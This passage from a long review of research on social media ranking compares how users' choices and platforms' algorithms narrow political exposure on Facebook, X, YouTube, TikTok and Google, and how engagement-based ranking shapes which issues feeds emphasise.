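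Twenty of them then each built a feed from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with an engagement feed, which ranked the same posts by the reactions they had originally received. They used rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top of two lists. The participants' feeds were less like the engagement feed than random feeds were. If people had ignored popularity, their feeds should have been about as far from the engagement feed as random ones, so they must have tended to rank popular posts lower or remove them.

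The result applies to a narrow group because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out people who showed no gap between their coins and their clicks. Participants built the feed for an invented character, such as a young conservative, and the engagement feed reflected everybody's reactions rather than the participants' own. The experiment therefore shows that these young adults disapproved of what the crowd reacted to, but not necessarily of what their own clicks would bring them.

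Earlier research, such as *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, had linked hostile posts with high engagement but could not show how much the platforms' ranking contributed. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts from both the ranked and the chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The users then answered questions about all the posts in a shuffled order. The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological feed in standard deviations.

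| What users reported | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political posts | 0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other party | 0.24 |
| Partisanship of posts | 0.24 |
| Feeling towards the other party after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all subjects | 0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, even though they wanted its political posts less. The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured their feeds only on particular days, but the comparison between their two feeds does not depend on either limitation.

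Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's twenty or so posts by whether the user said they wanted to see posts like them. The new list was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other party and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other party were about as common as before. Ranking by what users said they wanted would thus have produced a more congenial feed than ranking by engagement did. Contrary to the usual worry, the engagement ranking kept in posts from the other side that users would have removed.

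Kim and colleagues found no such narrowing. Their participants' feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing posts about as much as the engagement feed did. But the researchers had included a balance of views in the 15 posts, and many participants chose balance as a principle when they designed a feed for someone else. A person may think that a good feed includes the other party and still reject each angry post from it. In Milli and colleagues' study, half the available posts came from the engagement ranking, so users may have had few civil posts from the other side to accept.

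### The sum of many reactions

Step 3 is close to the truth, but "engagement" covers reactions that can conflict with each other. Platforms depend on advertising and want people to keep using them. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, a general goal of keeping users entertained is too vague for choosing between two posts, so platforms need something they can measure. They use engagement because it is plentiful. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms also predict users' answers to survey questions about posts, and that using these predictions can keep people coming back. But survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, and platforms still rely mainly on engagement.

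Whether maximising engagement favours agreement depends on the weights. In an invented case, a user has a 0.10 chance of liking a congenial post and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For an uncongenial post, the chances are 0.01 and 0.03. At X's August 2026 weights for likes and replies, the scores are:

congenial: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10

uncongenial: 0.5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.155

The uncongenial post comes first, although the user is ten times as likely to like the congenial one. If the model also predicts a one-in-two-thousand chance that she will report the uncongenial post, X's penalty for reports lowers that post's score by 0.117, to 0.038, and the congenial post comes first. Either post could therefore come first for the same user without any change in her politics.

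Step 4 also fits X poorly. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranked feed showed right-leaning users 24.5% more right-leaning content than the chronological feed did, as the argument predicts. But the ranked feed also showed left-leaning users 22.3% more right-leaning content, when the argument predicts they would see less.

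Epstein and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the X feeds of 715 Americans in autumn 2024. The accounts people followed posted content that fitted their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among posts from those accounts, X's ranking tended to promote the ones that did not fit, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive. Personal values differ from political opinions, so this is indirect evidence about political agreement. Still, the study separates the two kinds of personalisation, and the accounts people chose matched their values better than the posts the ranking promoted.

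Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop explains the party difference: Democrats reply to posts they object to, the model learns to predict more replies, and the feed shows them more such posts. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation by experiment.

### A loop built in the laboratory

A different loop, driven by approval, does have experimental support. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization*, D'Ignazi and colleagues first gave 432 people shuffled lists of articles to learn how they behaved. About half of the participants with extreme views said they would like or share the article they had opened, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists. The researchers then recruited 1,534 people for lists that changed as people used them:

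1. A participant sees ten articles about one event, opens one, and says whether she would like or share it.
2. The click adds one point to that article's popularity.
3. The software sorts the articles by points and shows the new order to the next participant.

In the neutral version, everybody shared a single list and only clicks counted. In the other, a like or share earned 100 extra points, and left, centre and right each had their own list, which counted only that group's reactions.

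The bonus gives people with extreme views more influence. If such a reader likes or shares half of the articles she opens, each of her clicks adds an average of 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points, compared with 36 for a centrist who does so 35% of the time. The separate lists remove the opposing votes that would have balanced hers. The articles she favours then rank higher, which brings them still more clicks.

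The table shows where each type of article ended up on average, with 1 as the top of the list.

| Article's stance | Shared list, clicks only | Left's own list | Right's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

Left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than in the neutral version. Most of the increase replaced clicks on centrist articles, which fell by 15% to 20%. Centrist participants' clicks did not change significantly.

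Because the second version combined the bonus with separate lists, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. In the researchers' simulations, both had an effect, and separate lists did more to drive left and right apart. The researchers ran each version only three times per topic, too few to test the difference by treating each run as one observation. The result held when they grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, which partly accounts for the influence of earlier clicks on later ones. They did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

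The experiment also made step 2 true by design. Participants could only like an article, share it or do nothing, so nobody could boost an opponent's article by replying to it in anger. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the loop could be stronger on real platforms, which have richer signals such as comments. But if many comments come from angry opponents, a ranking that counts them could show people more of the other side's posts. The experiment is good evidence about rankings that reward approval and separate people by politics, but weaker evidence about a feed like X's, where a reply can count as much as ten likes.

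Even in this favourable setting, the feed did more than automate each reader's own choices. A moderately left-wing participant received a list that earlier readers on the left had ranked, and the most eager of them held extreme views. She might click on an extreme article because it was near the top, and so help to keep it there for the next reader. Unlike Festinger's car buyer, who looked for advertisements that praised his own car, she was choosing from a list ordered by other people's preferences.

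## How much users and ranking each narrow what people see

If most of the posts in a woman's feed match her views, she may have chosen accounts that post similar views, or the ranking may have left out posts that don't match. Since 2015, researchers have tried to measure how much each contributes.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

A filter bubble forms when personalised ranking narrows what a person sees. In an echo chamber, most of the information available to a person agrees with them because of choices people make, such as whom to befriend, which accounts to follow and which websites to visit. If a liberal unfollows every conservative she knows, she is building an echo chamber. If she follows as many conservatives as liberals but her feed shows her only the liberals' posts, she is in a filter bubble. As Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) point out in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure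 to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, both ideas predict that partisans see and select a lot of content that fits their views.

Researchers have also used "filter bubble" for several different things. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) examined 40 studies for *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* and found three kinds of measurement under the one label:

- how narrow a system's recommendations are
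- how narrow a range of content users click on or watch
- how far users' preferences harden or shift over time

Suppose an app offers a reader ten left-wing and ten right-wing articles every day. She opens only the left-wing ones, and a year later her opinions are the same. A researcher would find a severe filter bubble by measuring her clicks, but none by measuring the app's recommendations or her opinions.

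Under the definition used here, only the recommendations could show a filter bubble, and only if they were narrower than what the user would have seen without personalised ranking. Researchers therefore need an unpersonalised baseline to compare them with.

### Facebook in 2014

Researchers can use the inventory as a baseline. They calculate what share of it is cross-cutting, then do the same for the posts that appeared on screen and the posts that users clicked. If the share falls between the inventory and the screen, they attribute the drop to the ranking. If it falls between the screen and the clicks, they attribute the drop to the user.

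*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked at Facebook, compared how much users and ranking each narrow what people see. It covered 10.1 million American users who stated their politics in their profiles, and 226,000 links to hard news (national news, politics and world affairs), over six months from July 2014. The researchers classified each story by the politics of the people who shared it, so a story counted as conservative if mostly conservatives shared it, regardless of its content. The inventory, which was every such link that a user's friends had shared, came to about 3.8 billion potential views across all users. Of these, 903 million appeared on users' screens, and users clicked 59 million times.

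According to Facebook's announcement of the results, an average of 29.5% of the hard news that people's friends shared was cross-cutting, compared with 28.9% of what the feed showed and 24.9% of what people clicked. Ranking therefore lowered the cross-cutting share by 0.6 percentage points, and users' clicks lowered it by another 4.

Friends made a bigger difference, at least for liberals. If links had come from random users, about 45% of the hard news reaching liberals and 40% of that reaching conservatives would have been cross-cutting. Among links from friends, the figures were 24% and 35%. Facebook friendships mostly came from school, family and work, so much of this narrowing was probably de facto selectivity rather than a preference for agreeable news.

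### Shares and chances

Bakshy and colleagues also reported that ranking made a cross-cutting link in a user's inventory less likely to reach the screen than a congenial one, by 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. These figures look much larger than 0.6 points because they compare chances rather than shares.

Suppose a liberal's friends share 70 congenial links and 30 cross-cutting ones, and the feed shows her half of the congenial links, or 35. At the same rate, it would show her 15 cross-cutting links. If each cross-cutting link is 8% less likely to appear, it shows her 13.8 on average. Cross-cutting links then make up 28.3% of what she sees (13.8 / 48.8), compared with 30% of what her friends share. The share falls by only 1.7 points because the 8% reduction applies to fewer than a third of the links. Facebook reported an even smaller drop, probably because its calculation averages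 over users and links differently.

The effect of users' clicks can be measured on the same scale as the effect of ranking. After adjusting for a link's position in the feed, Bakshy and colleagues estimated that conservatives were 17% less likely to click on a cross-cutting link than on a congenial one, and liberals 6% less likely. They concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than ranking did. This was clearly true for conservatives, for whom the ranking effect was 5%, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicks, at 8%. A summary printed in *Science* put the effects at 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, which doesn't match the figures for either group.

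### The critics and the reply

In *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015), published by the Social Media Collective, Christian Sandvig objected to the Facebook study's sample. Only 9% of Facebook users stated their politics in their profiles, and the researchers could interpret 46% of those statements, which left about 4% of users. People who state their politics in their profiles may well treat political news differently from everyone else.

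Bakshy, Messing and Adamic replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that their sample made up 25% of active American adults on Facebook. Both percentages can describe the same 10.1 million people, because Sandvig's is a share of all users and theirs is a share of the roughly 40 million adults who logged in on most days. They had chosen people who called themselves liberal or conservative because many worries about echo chambers concern that group, and they agreed that the results did not describe the whole public. Within the sample, people with weaker political affiliations had more cross-cutting content at every stage. More typical users may therefore have had more mixed feeds, but this does not show whether ranking narrowed those feeds more or less.

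Sandvig's other objection applies to any sample. Users choose from what the ranking has already selected, so he thought it made little sense to compare the effect of their choices with the effect of the ranking. He likened it to asking whether smoking or mining is more dangerous when the people in the study are coal miners who smoke.

The ranking also depends on past clicks. If a conservative skips liberal stories in June and the feed shows him fewer of them in July, the method attributes the July change to ranking, although his own choices led to it. The comparison still supports the narrower conclusion that the mix of news in 2014 would have changed very little if Facebook had shown people everything their friends shared.

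### 208 million users in 2020

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison for the 2020 American election. It used aggregated data on 208 million users, so the objection about a small and unusual sample does not apply. It measured segregation, which is 0 if liberals and conservatives have the same news sources in the same proportions and 1 if they share none.

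González-Bailón and colleagues found that segregation was high in the inventory, higher in what appeared on people's screens, and highest in what they engaged with. They found a large set of sources that only conservatives used, with no liberal equivalent. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners identified as misinformation came from those sources.

Messing, who had left Facebook in January 2020, disputed the claim that ranking had increased segregation. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), he pointed out that the increase appeared when the researchers grouped links by website, but not when they treated each story separately. He explains in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the grouping matters because conservatives may share Bret Stephens's columns in the *New York Times* while liberals share Nicholas Kristof's.

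Ranking could increase segregation by website without increasing segregation by story. In an invented example, half of the links in an inventory lead to YouTube and half to partisan news sites, and each video or article reaches only one side. Segregation by story is 1, but segregation by website is 0.5 because YouTube's overall audience is evenly split. If the ranking then drops half of the YouTube links, segregation by website rises to 0.67 while segregation by story stays at 1. Messing suggested that something like this might have happened, perhaps because Facebook's own videos load faster and so rank above links to YouTube.

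González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average was flat because ranking increased segregation in posts from friends and pages but greatly reduced it in posts from Facebook groups. They added that the set of stories with an almost purely conservative audience grew after ranking, whether counted by website or by story. So Messing was right that ranking barely changed segregation by story across the whole feed, but ranking did change segregation within parts of the feed.

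They also disagreed about the baseline. Messing cited a companion experiment in which ranked feeds contained less like-minded political content than chronological feeds did. González-Bailón and Lazer answered that the experiment covered only about 23,000 users and did not compare exposure with inventory. They added that ranking had increased exposure to like-minded sources across posts of every kind.

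These results can all be true because some compare the ranked feed with the inventory and others compare it with a chronological feed. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. If those accounts are also the most partisan, ranking can make a feed narrower than the inventory but broader than a chronological feed.

The effect may also have differed by party. Messing interpreted the 2020 data as showing that ranking moved both liberals' and conservatives' feeds towards liberal content, which would have narrowed what liberals saw and broadened what conservatives saw. He thought Facebook might have removed or demoted conservative posts more often than liberal ones for breaking its rules.

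### Slant within outlets

Later research supports Messing's point about websites. Green and colleagues found the same difference between websites and individual stories on both Facebook and Twitter, according to Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance*. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured the slant of the articles themselves rather than the politics of the people who shared them. They trained a language model on experts' ratings, then used it to score about a million articles that some 100 American outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet.

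They then compared the articles that Republicans and Democrats clicked on Facebook. The gap in average slant was 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. If they had given every article its outlet's average slant, they would have missed about a third of this gap.

Most of the gap was there before anyone clicked. The articles that appeared in people's feeds accounted for 83% of it, which leaves 17% for users' choices among them. Braghieri and colleagues also estimated that if feeds had simply contained what people's friends shared, the gap in exposure would still have been at least 60% as large. Combining the two estimates gives a rough breakdown of the gap in clicks:

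- friends' sharing: at least 0.60 × 83% ≈ 50%
- everything else that shaped the feed: at most 83% − 50% = 33%
- users' choice of what to click: 17%

"Everything else" includes both the ranking and the pages and groups people followed, so these figures do not show whether ranking mattered more than clicks. They fit the older finding that friends narrowed what liberals saw more than ranking or clicks did.

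### Following the other side's outlets

Comparisons of inventory and exposure take the accounts that people follow as given. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2019) describes a 2018 Facebook experiment that changed those accounts at random. Levy invited some of the 37,492 participants to follow four liberal outlets, including MSNBC, and others to follow four conservative ones, including Fox News. A control group received no invitation. About half of those invited followed at least one outlet. A smaller group of participants installed a browser extension that recorded which posts appeared in their feeds.

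Participants saw more posts from the outlets on offer when those outlets were congenial. Levy divided this difference into three parts:

- People were less likely to follow uncongenial outlets.
- Facebook showed people fewer posts from the uncongenial outlets they did follow.
- People whom Levy invited to follow uncongenial outlets used Facebook less.

All three contributed, but Facebook's ranking contributed the most. Levy calls this a filter bubble.

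Ranking may have had a smaller effect in 2014 because Bakshy and colleagues studied links that friends had shared, whereas Levy studied posts from news outlets. A friend's link to an opposing article may rank highly because the user often reacts to that friend, but she has no such history with an outlet she has just followed.

Levy's evidence is stronger than a comparison of inventory with exposure because Levy randomly assigned which outlets each person could easily follow. But people's behavior after that was not randomized. If a liberal followed Fox News and then scrolled past its posts, Facebook may have shown her fewer of them as a result, and Levy's calculation would count that as an effect of ranking.

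The invitations also had a small effect on affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. About two months later, this gap was 0.58 degrees smaller on a 0-to-100 scale among people Levy had invited to follow uncongenial outlets than among those invited to follow congenial ones. For comparison, the gap grew by 3.83 degrees in the United States between 1996 and 2016. Levy found no evidence that the outlets changed people's opinions on political issues.

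### Google Search

On Google Search, users' choices seem to have mattered much more than the ranking. During the 2018 and 2020 American elections, Robertson and colleagues recruited people to install a browser extension that saved the search results on their screens. It captured results for 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The researchers scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table gives the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

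| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from search results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups similar sites, and they chose more partisan ones from the results. Their overall browsing, including sites they reached without Google, was even more partisan. The differences in what Google showed them were largely due to their search terms and characteristics such as age.

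People type what they want into a search engine, so it has to guess less than a feed does, and the result is weak evidence about feeds. Robertson and colleagues also scored whole websites, so they would have missed any tendency for Google to show Republicans and Democrats different stories from the same site.

### Bots that copy real viewers

None of these records show what a person would have watched if she had followed recommendations alone. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to find out by using bots, which they describe in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of real Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and ran the experiment in early 2023:

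1. Four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube has the same information about each.
2. One bot continues with the next 60 videos that the person really watched.
3. The other three follow recommendations for 60 videos. One always picks the top video in the sidebar, another picks from the sidebar at random, and another picks from the homepage at random.
4. The researchers compare how partisan the last 60 videos were for each bot.

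The experiment used 125 viewing histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. An additional experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube responds when a viewer's habits change. After bots with a far-right history switched to centrist videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

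YouTube's recommendations in 2023 were more moderate than the habits of its most extreme viewers, which is good evidence that the site wasn't pushing them toward greater extremes. But recommendations may still have helped form those habits. The real people had chosen their videos on a site that was making recommendations to them, so the experiment compares recommendations alone with a mixture of recommendations and choice.

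The bots also packed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. YouTube had changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their findings do not apply to earlier years.

### TikTok and a news app

TikTok's main feed depends much less than Facebook's on whom a user follows. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report 323 week-long runs with bots during the presidential campaign. Partisan bots first watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then watched the feed's recommendations for six days, while neutral bots skipped the first step.

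Both Democratic and Republican bots received more congenial content than neutral bots, so the feed responded to their apparent politics. But Republican bots received about 11.5% more congenial content than Democratic bots, while Democratic bots received about 7.5% more cross-cutting content. Most of this difference came from videos attacking a party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic bots saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those that Republican bots saw.

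The researchers could not identify the cause of the imbalance, but differences in likes, comments and views did not explain it. They could classify only about a quarter of the recommendations because the rest had no transcript. The bots also watched whatever video came next. TikTok might have shown fewer attacks on Democrats to a real Democrat who skipped them.

A newer study, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), compares the articles a mobile news app recommended with the articles users opened. It uses the app's records from January to June 2026, which also include users' stated interests. Park measured topics and publishers, not political leaning, and the records do not show whether a recommended article appeared on screen.

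The most common topic made up 37% of recommendations and 69% of clicks, which suggests that users narrowed their own reading. But part of the difference in variety arises because people click on fewer articles than they are shown. Someone who opens three articles cannot read about more than three topics, even if the app recommended fifty articles on ten. Park corrected for this by comparing each user's clicks with an equally large random sample of that user's recommendations. Among people with at least ten clicks, the difference in topic variety almost vanished. In a group with fuller records, however, clicks were still more concentrated on a few topics than recommendations were. The same problem could affect any study that compares the variety of people's clicks with the variety of what they saw. An average share, such as the 24.9% from Facebook, would not fall merely because people clicked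 on few links.

The personalised list was also a minor route to the news in this app, where about two-thirds of all clicks came through headline sections. Only 11.3% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles from the user's list for that day. The figure would have been 9.1% if the app had picked at random from the articles it recommended to anyone that day. Users' stated interests were a better guide to what they clicked. They included the user's most-clicked topic 77% of the time, compared with 62% when Park shuffled the interests among users.

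### Where the inventory comes from

Platforms help build a user's inventory, though studies that compare inventory with exposure treat it as the user's own choice. Facebook recommends friends, pages and groups, and each one a user accepts adds posts to her inventory. González-Bailón and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Messing quotes, that the inventory "results from another curation process". Messing has also conceded that the 2015 paper's conclusion about individual choice ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations.

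Suppose a new user would, without any suggestions, follow accounts whose posts were 40% cross-cutting. The platform suggests like-minded pages, she follows them, and the cross-cutting share of her inventory falls to 30%. Ranking then lowers the share she sees to 29%. A researcher who compared inventory with exposure would attribute one percentage point to ranking and the other ten to her own choices, although she would not have followed those pages without the suggestions. Ranking can also change which accounts people follow, as it did in the 2023 experiment on X.

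Researchers can also make the opposite error and attribute narrowing to the ranking when it may only be repeating the user's earlier choices. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports experiments on YouTube, notes that what people watch may also change their tastes. Comparing two feeds on one account does not solve the problem. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* notes that on X, reactions to posts in one feed may change what the other shows.

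The Facebook figures from 2014 also describe a kind of feed that has largely disappeared. González-Bailón and Lazer note that since 2020 Facebook has introduced posts that its algorithm alone selects, so a user's friends no longer limit what she can see.

None of these studies separated the user's influence from the platform's. To do that, researchers would need to randomise both the suggestions and the ranking for new accounts from the day they opened, then follow those accounts for months as people built their networks.

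## What decides which issues a feed emphasises

Studies of filter bubbles sort posts by political side, but agenda-setting concerns which subjects the posts cover. In newspapers and broadcasting, the mix of subjects depended on gatekeeping, in which journalists and editors choose which events become news and how prominent each one is. An editor who put food prices on a front page in 1968 had judged that story more important than the rest of the day's wire copy, or at least more likely to sell papers.

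Algorithmic gatekeeping is the selection and ordering of posts by a ranking system. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this gatekeeping, which relies on engagement, with editorial gatekeeping, which relies on journalistic norms. The difference is partly one of degree, since editors also wanted readers and engineers also make choices, such as how much a reply should count. But a model that predicts likes and replies can order posts about food prices and a war without estimating how important either is, whereas an editor needed some opinion about which mattered more that day.

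### Four influences on the mix

How much of a feed an issue takes up depends on four things:

- News outlets choose what to report and what to post.
- Other users, including politicians, post about what concerns them and pass on some of the outlets' stories.
- The ranking rule determines which of these posts reach the screen.
- The platform may have a policy of showing more or less political content, whatever reactions its model predicts.

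The first two determine how many posts about an issue are in the inventory, and the other two determine what fraction of those posts a user sees. If *s* is the number of posts about an issue and *m* is the fraction shown, then

issue's share of the feed = *s* × *m* / (sum of *s* × *m* over all issues)

In this invented example, an inventory contains 100 posts about three issues:

| Issue | Posts in inventory | Fraction shown | Posts shown | Share of feed |
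|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food prices | 50 | 20% | 10 | 33% |
| Immigration | 30 | 50% | 15 | 50% |
| Climate | 20 | 25% | 5 | 17% |

Outlets and users posted the most about food prices, but the feed gave the most space to immigration. A researcher who counted only the posts on screen could not tell whether journalists or the ranking had put immigration first.

The influences also affect each other, because publishers notice what a platform rewards. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, and analysed posts that a sample of those pages and groups published between 2012 and 2023. About 18% of the content was political. They report that this share rose sharply because non-political content shrank after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour friends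 and family over pages. Their data cover what pages and groups published, not what feeds displayed, so the change in ranking may also have changed the inventory, if pages about hobbies and entertainment posted less once Facebook showed their posts to fewer people.

### How an issue rises without anyone choosing it

Immigration could have gained its place in the example simply because people argue about it. Suppose that a typical post about food prices has a 0.06 chance of a like and a 0.005 chance of a reply, while a typical post about immigration has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply. At X's August 2026 weights, the scores are:

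food prices: 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.055

immigration: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.12

The weights and the replies together more than doubled the score of immigration posts relative to posts about food prices. The engineers who set the weights need not have had any issue in mind, and the people who replied were only answering a post.

When a post rises in a feed, more people see it and can react to it, which may push it higher. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues measured how rank affects reactions and how reactions affect rank on Reddit's r/popular, a feed of trending posts that is the same for every user. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023, then analysed a random 10,000 of the 134,661 posts they captured. To estimate these effects, they compared posts that were alike in age, rank, title wording and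 earlier comments, but differed in what happened next.

Posts that had received more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up in the next two minutes, and about 12% lower odds of moving down. Moving up by at least one place raised the rate of new comments by 8%. Each effect is small, but posts spent an average of six hours in the top 100, so comments and rank had time to raise each other repeatedly.

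Di Marco and colleagues argue that ranking by engagement tends to promote content that provokes outrage or fear, which would favour some issues over others. On r/popular, the amount of commenting mattered more than its tone. The proportion of toxic or moderator-removed comments had no significant effect on whether a post moved up or down.

Matching cannot rule out every other explanation. A post about a breaking story might attract comments and upvotes at the same time, and the upvotes could have raised it in the feed. The study also tracked posts rather than issues, and about half of the posts were images. It shows how reactions could make a subject more prominent, but it doesn't identify which subjects gained prominence this way.

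### Is this still an agenda?

McCombs defined the media agenda as a pattern of coverage, so a feed can have an agenda without anybody drawing up a list of issues, and most feeds have no such list. Even in 1968, the pattern emerged from many separate decisions, and no one in Chapel Hill decided that foreign policy should receive 10% of the major news items. A feed has an agenda if some issues take up more of the screen than others, and researchers can measure it by classifying the posts a user saw and counting them by issue.

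Newspaper readers could see from a front-page headline that an editor thought a story important, and could take that as a reason to think so too. A post at the top of a ranked feed carries no such endorsement, and users may know it is there because people like them tend to reply to such posts. The lack of endorsement should make little difference if agenda-setting works by bringing issues to mind. But if it works because audiences trust editors to judge what matters, a feed should have a weaker effect than a newspaper with the same mix of issues.

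Some platforms publish an explicit list of subjects. Twitter's Trending Topics page ranked hashtags and phrases, so it resembled an agenda more closely than the main feed did. The thesis *Quantifying Agenda Setting Effects on Twitter and Digital Media* examined a coordinated campaign to get hashtags that favoured India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party onto that page. The hashtags did trend, but the organisers had little control over what people said with them. The widely shared tweets that used the hashtags came from people outside the campaign and differed in meaning from the campaign's own. Appearing on the page may have had a small effect on how much people used a hashtag.

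### What audits of feeds have counted

Most audits of political content in feeds have measured which parties or sources the ranking favours. Their results are only indirect evidence about agenda-setting, because a party's posts can be about any issue.

Huszár and colleagues carried out the best-known audit before Twitter was sold and renamed X. Twitter had randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed and others to the ranked one. They compared how likely a set of tweets was to appear in each feed and called the result amplification. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) dates the audit to before March 2023, when Twitter first released its ranking code, so the audit describes a system that X has since replaced. Random assignment makes the audit strong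 evidence about parties. But if right-wing politicians tweeted mostly about taxes in one country and immigration in another, the same amplification would have favoured different issues.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues made a more recent comparison in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting just after polls opened in the American presidential election. A language model operated each account as one of 14 invented characters, whose age, education and politics came from census and survey data. Each account had four sessions a day on the ranked feed and four on the chronological one. It could like posts, follow their authors, read replies or do nothing.

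Political posts made up 38.0% of the chronological feed. Their share was 14.2% higher in the ranked feed, at about 43.4%. The share of right-leaning posts rose by about 3.5 percentage points and that of posts without a clear side by about 2.3. The share of left-leaning posts fell by about 0.4 points, a change that could be due to chance.

The share of political posts comes closer to measuring a feed's agenda than party leaning does, because it shows how much of the feed was about politics rather than sport, music and other subjects. It doesn't show whether the additional posts were about the border, inflation or the vote count. The accounts were also new, and some of the increase may have come from strangers' posts rather than from the order in which posts appeared.

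Figeac and colleagues audited YouTube's News section in France during the 2022 presidential campaign. Between January and the first round of voting in April, they ran more than 12,000 sessions with automated browsers that had no viewing history. Each browser opened a random video from the section, let YouTube play four more, and recorded the recommendations beside them. The researchers then classified the 1,000 most recommended sources, which supplied about 90% of the 1.31 million recommendations.

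| Source of recommended videos | First step | Fifth step |
|---|---|---|
| Television channels | 96,000 | 74,000 |
| Radio stations | 63,000 | 50,000 |
| Online news sites | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Print press | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| YouTube creators, including politicians | 51,000 | 65,000 |

Creators' share of these recommendations rose from 20% to 30%. Figeac and colleagues conclude that YouTube favoured creators over established journalism even before it knew anything about a viewer. The figures for the first step don't clearly support this, since established outlets had 80% of the recommendations. To tell whether either share reflects favouritism, one would need to know how many videos each group had uploaded, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the ranking from that of the supply of videos.

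The same problem affects their most striking result. YouTube recommended videos by far-left and far-right politicians much more often than videos by other politicians. The researchers' statistical models include about 88,000 recommendations for the far left and 15,000 for the far right, but fewer than 450 each for the centre, the moderate left and the moderate right. (Elsewhere the paper gives 444,116 for the far left, which is more than its total for all creators.) But the 1,000 sources included only five channels from the moderate left and two from the centre. YouTube may have ranked moderate politicians' videos low, or few of these politicians may have posted many videos. The audit also measured sources and party positions rather than issues, so a video by Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the researchers class as far left, could have been about pensions or nuclear power.

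The sources a feed favours can still affect which issues it emphasises, if different kinds of outlet cover different issues. In *Are partisan, unreliable, digital-born, and mass-oriented media more likely to thrive*, Yang, Yang and colleagues compared 766 American outlets' engagement on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with their web traffic. Partisan outlets did better on the platforms than their web traffic would suggest, and so did outlets that began online, compared with newspapers. Gauthier and colleagues found that in 2023 X's ranked feed also demoted news organisations' posts. If partisan outlets run more stories about immigration than newspapers do, a platform that favours partisan outlets will carry more about immigration too. To show that this happens, researchers would need to classify posts by issue as well as by source.

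### Outlets that follow one another

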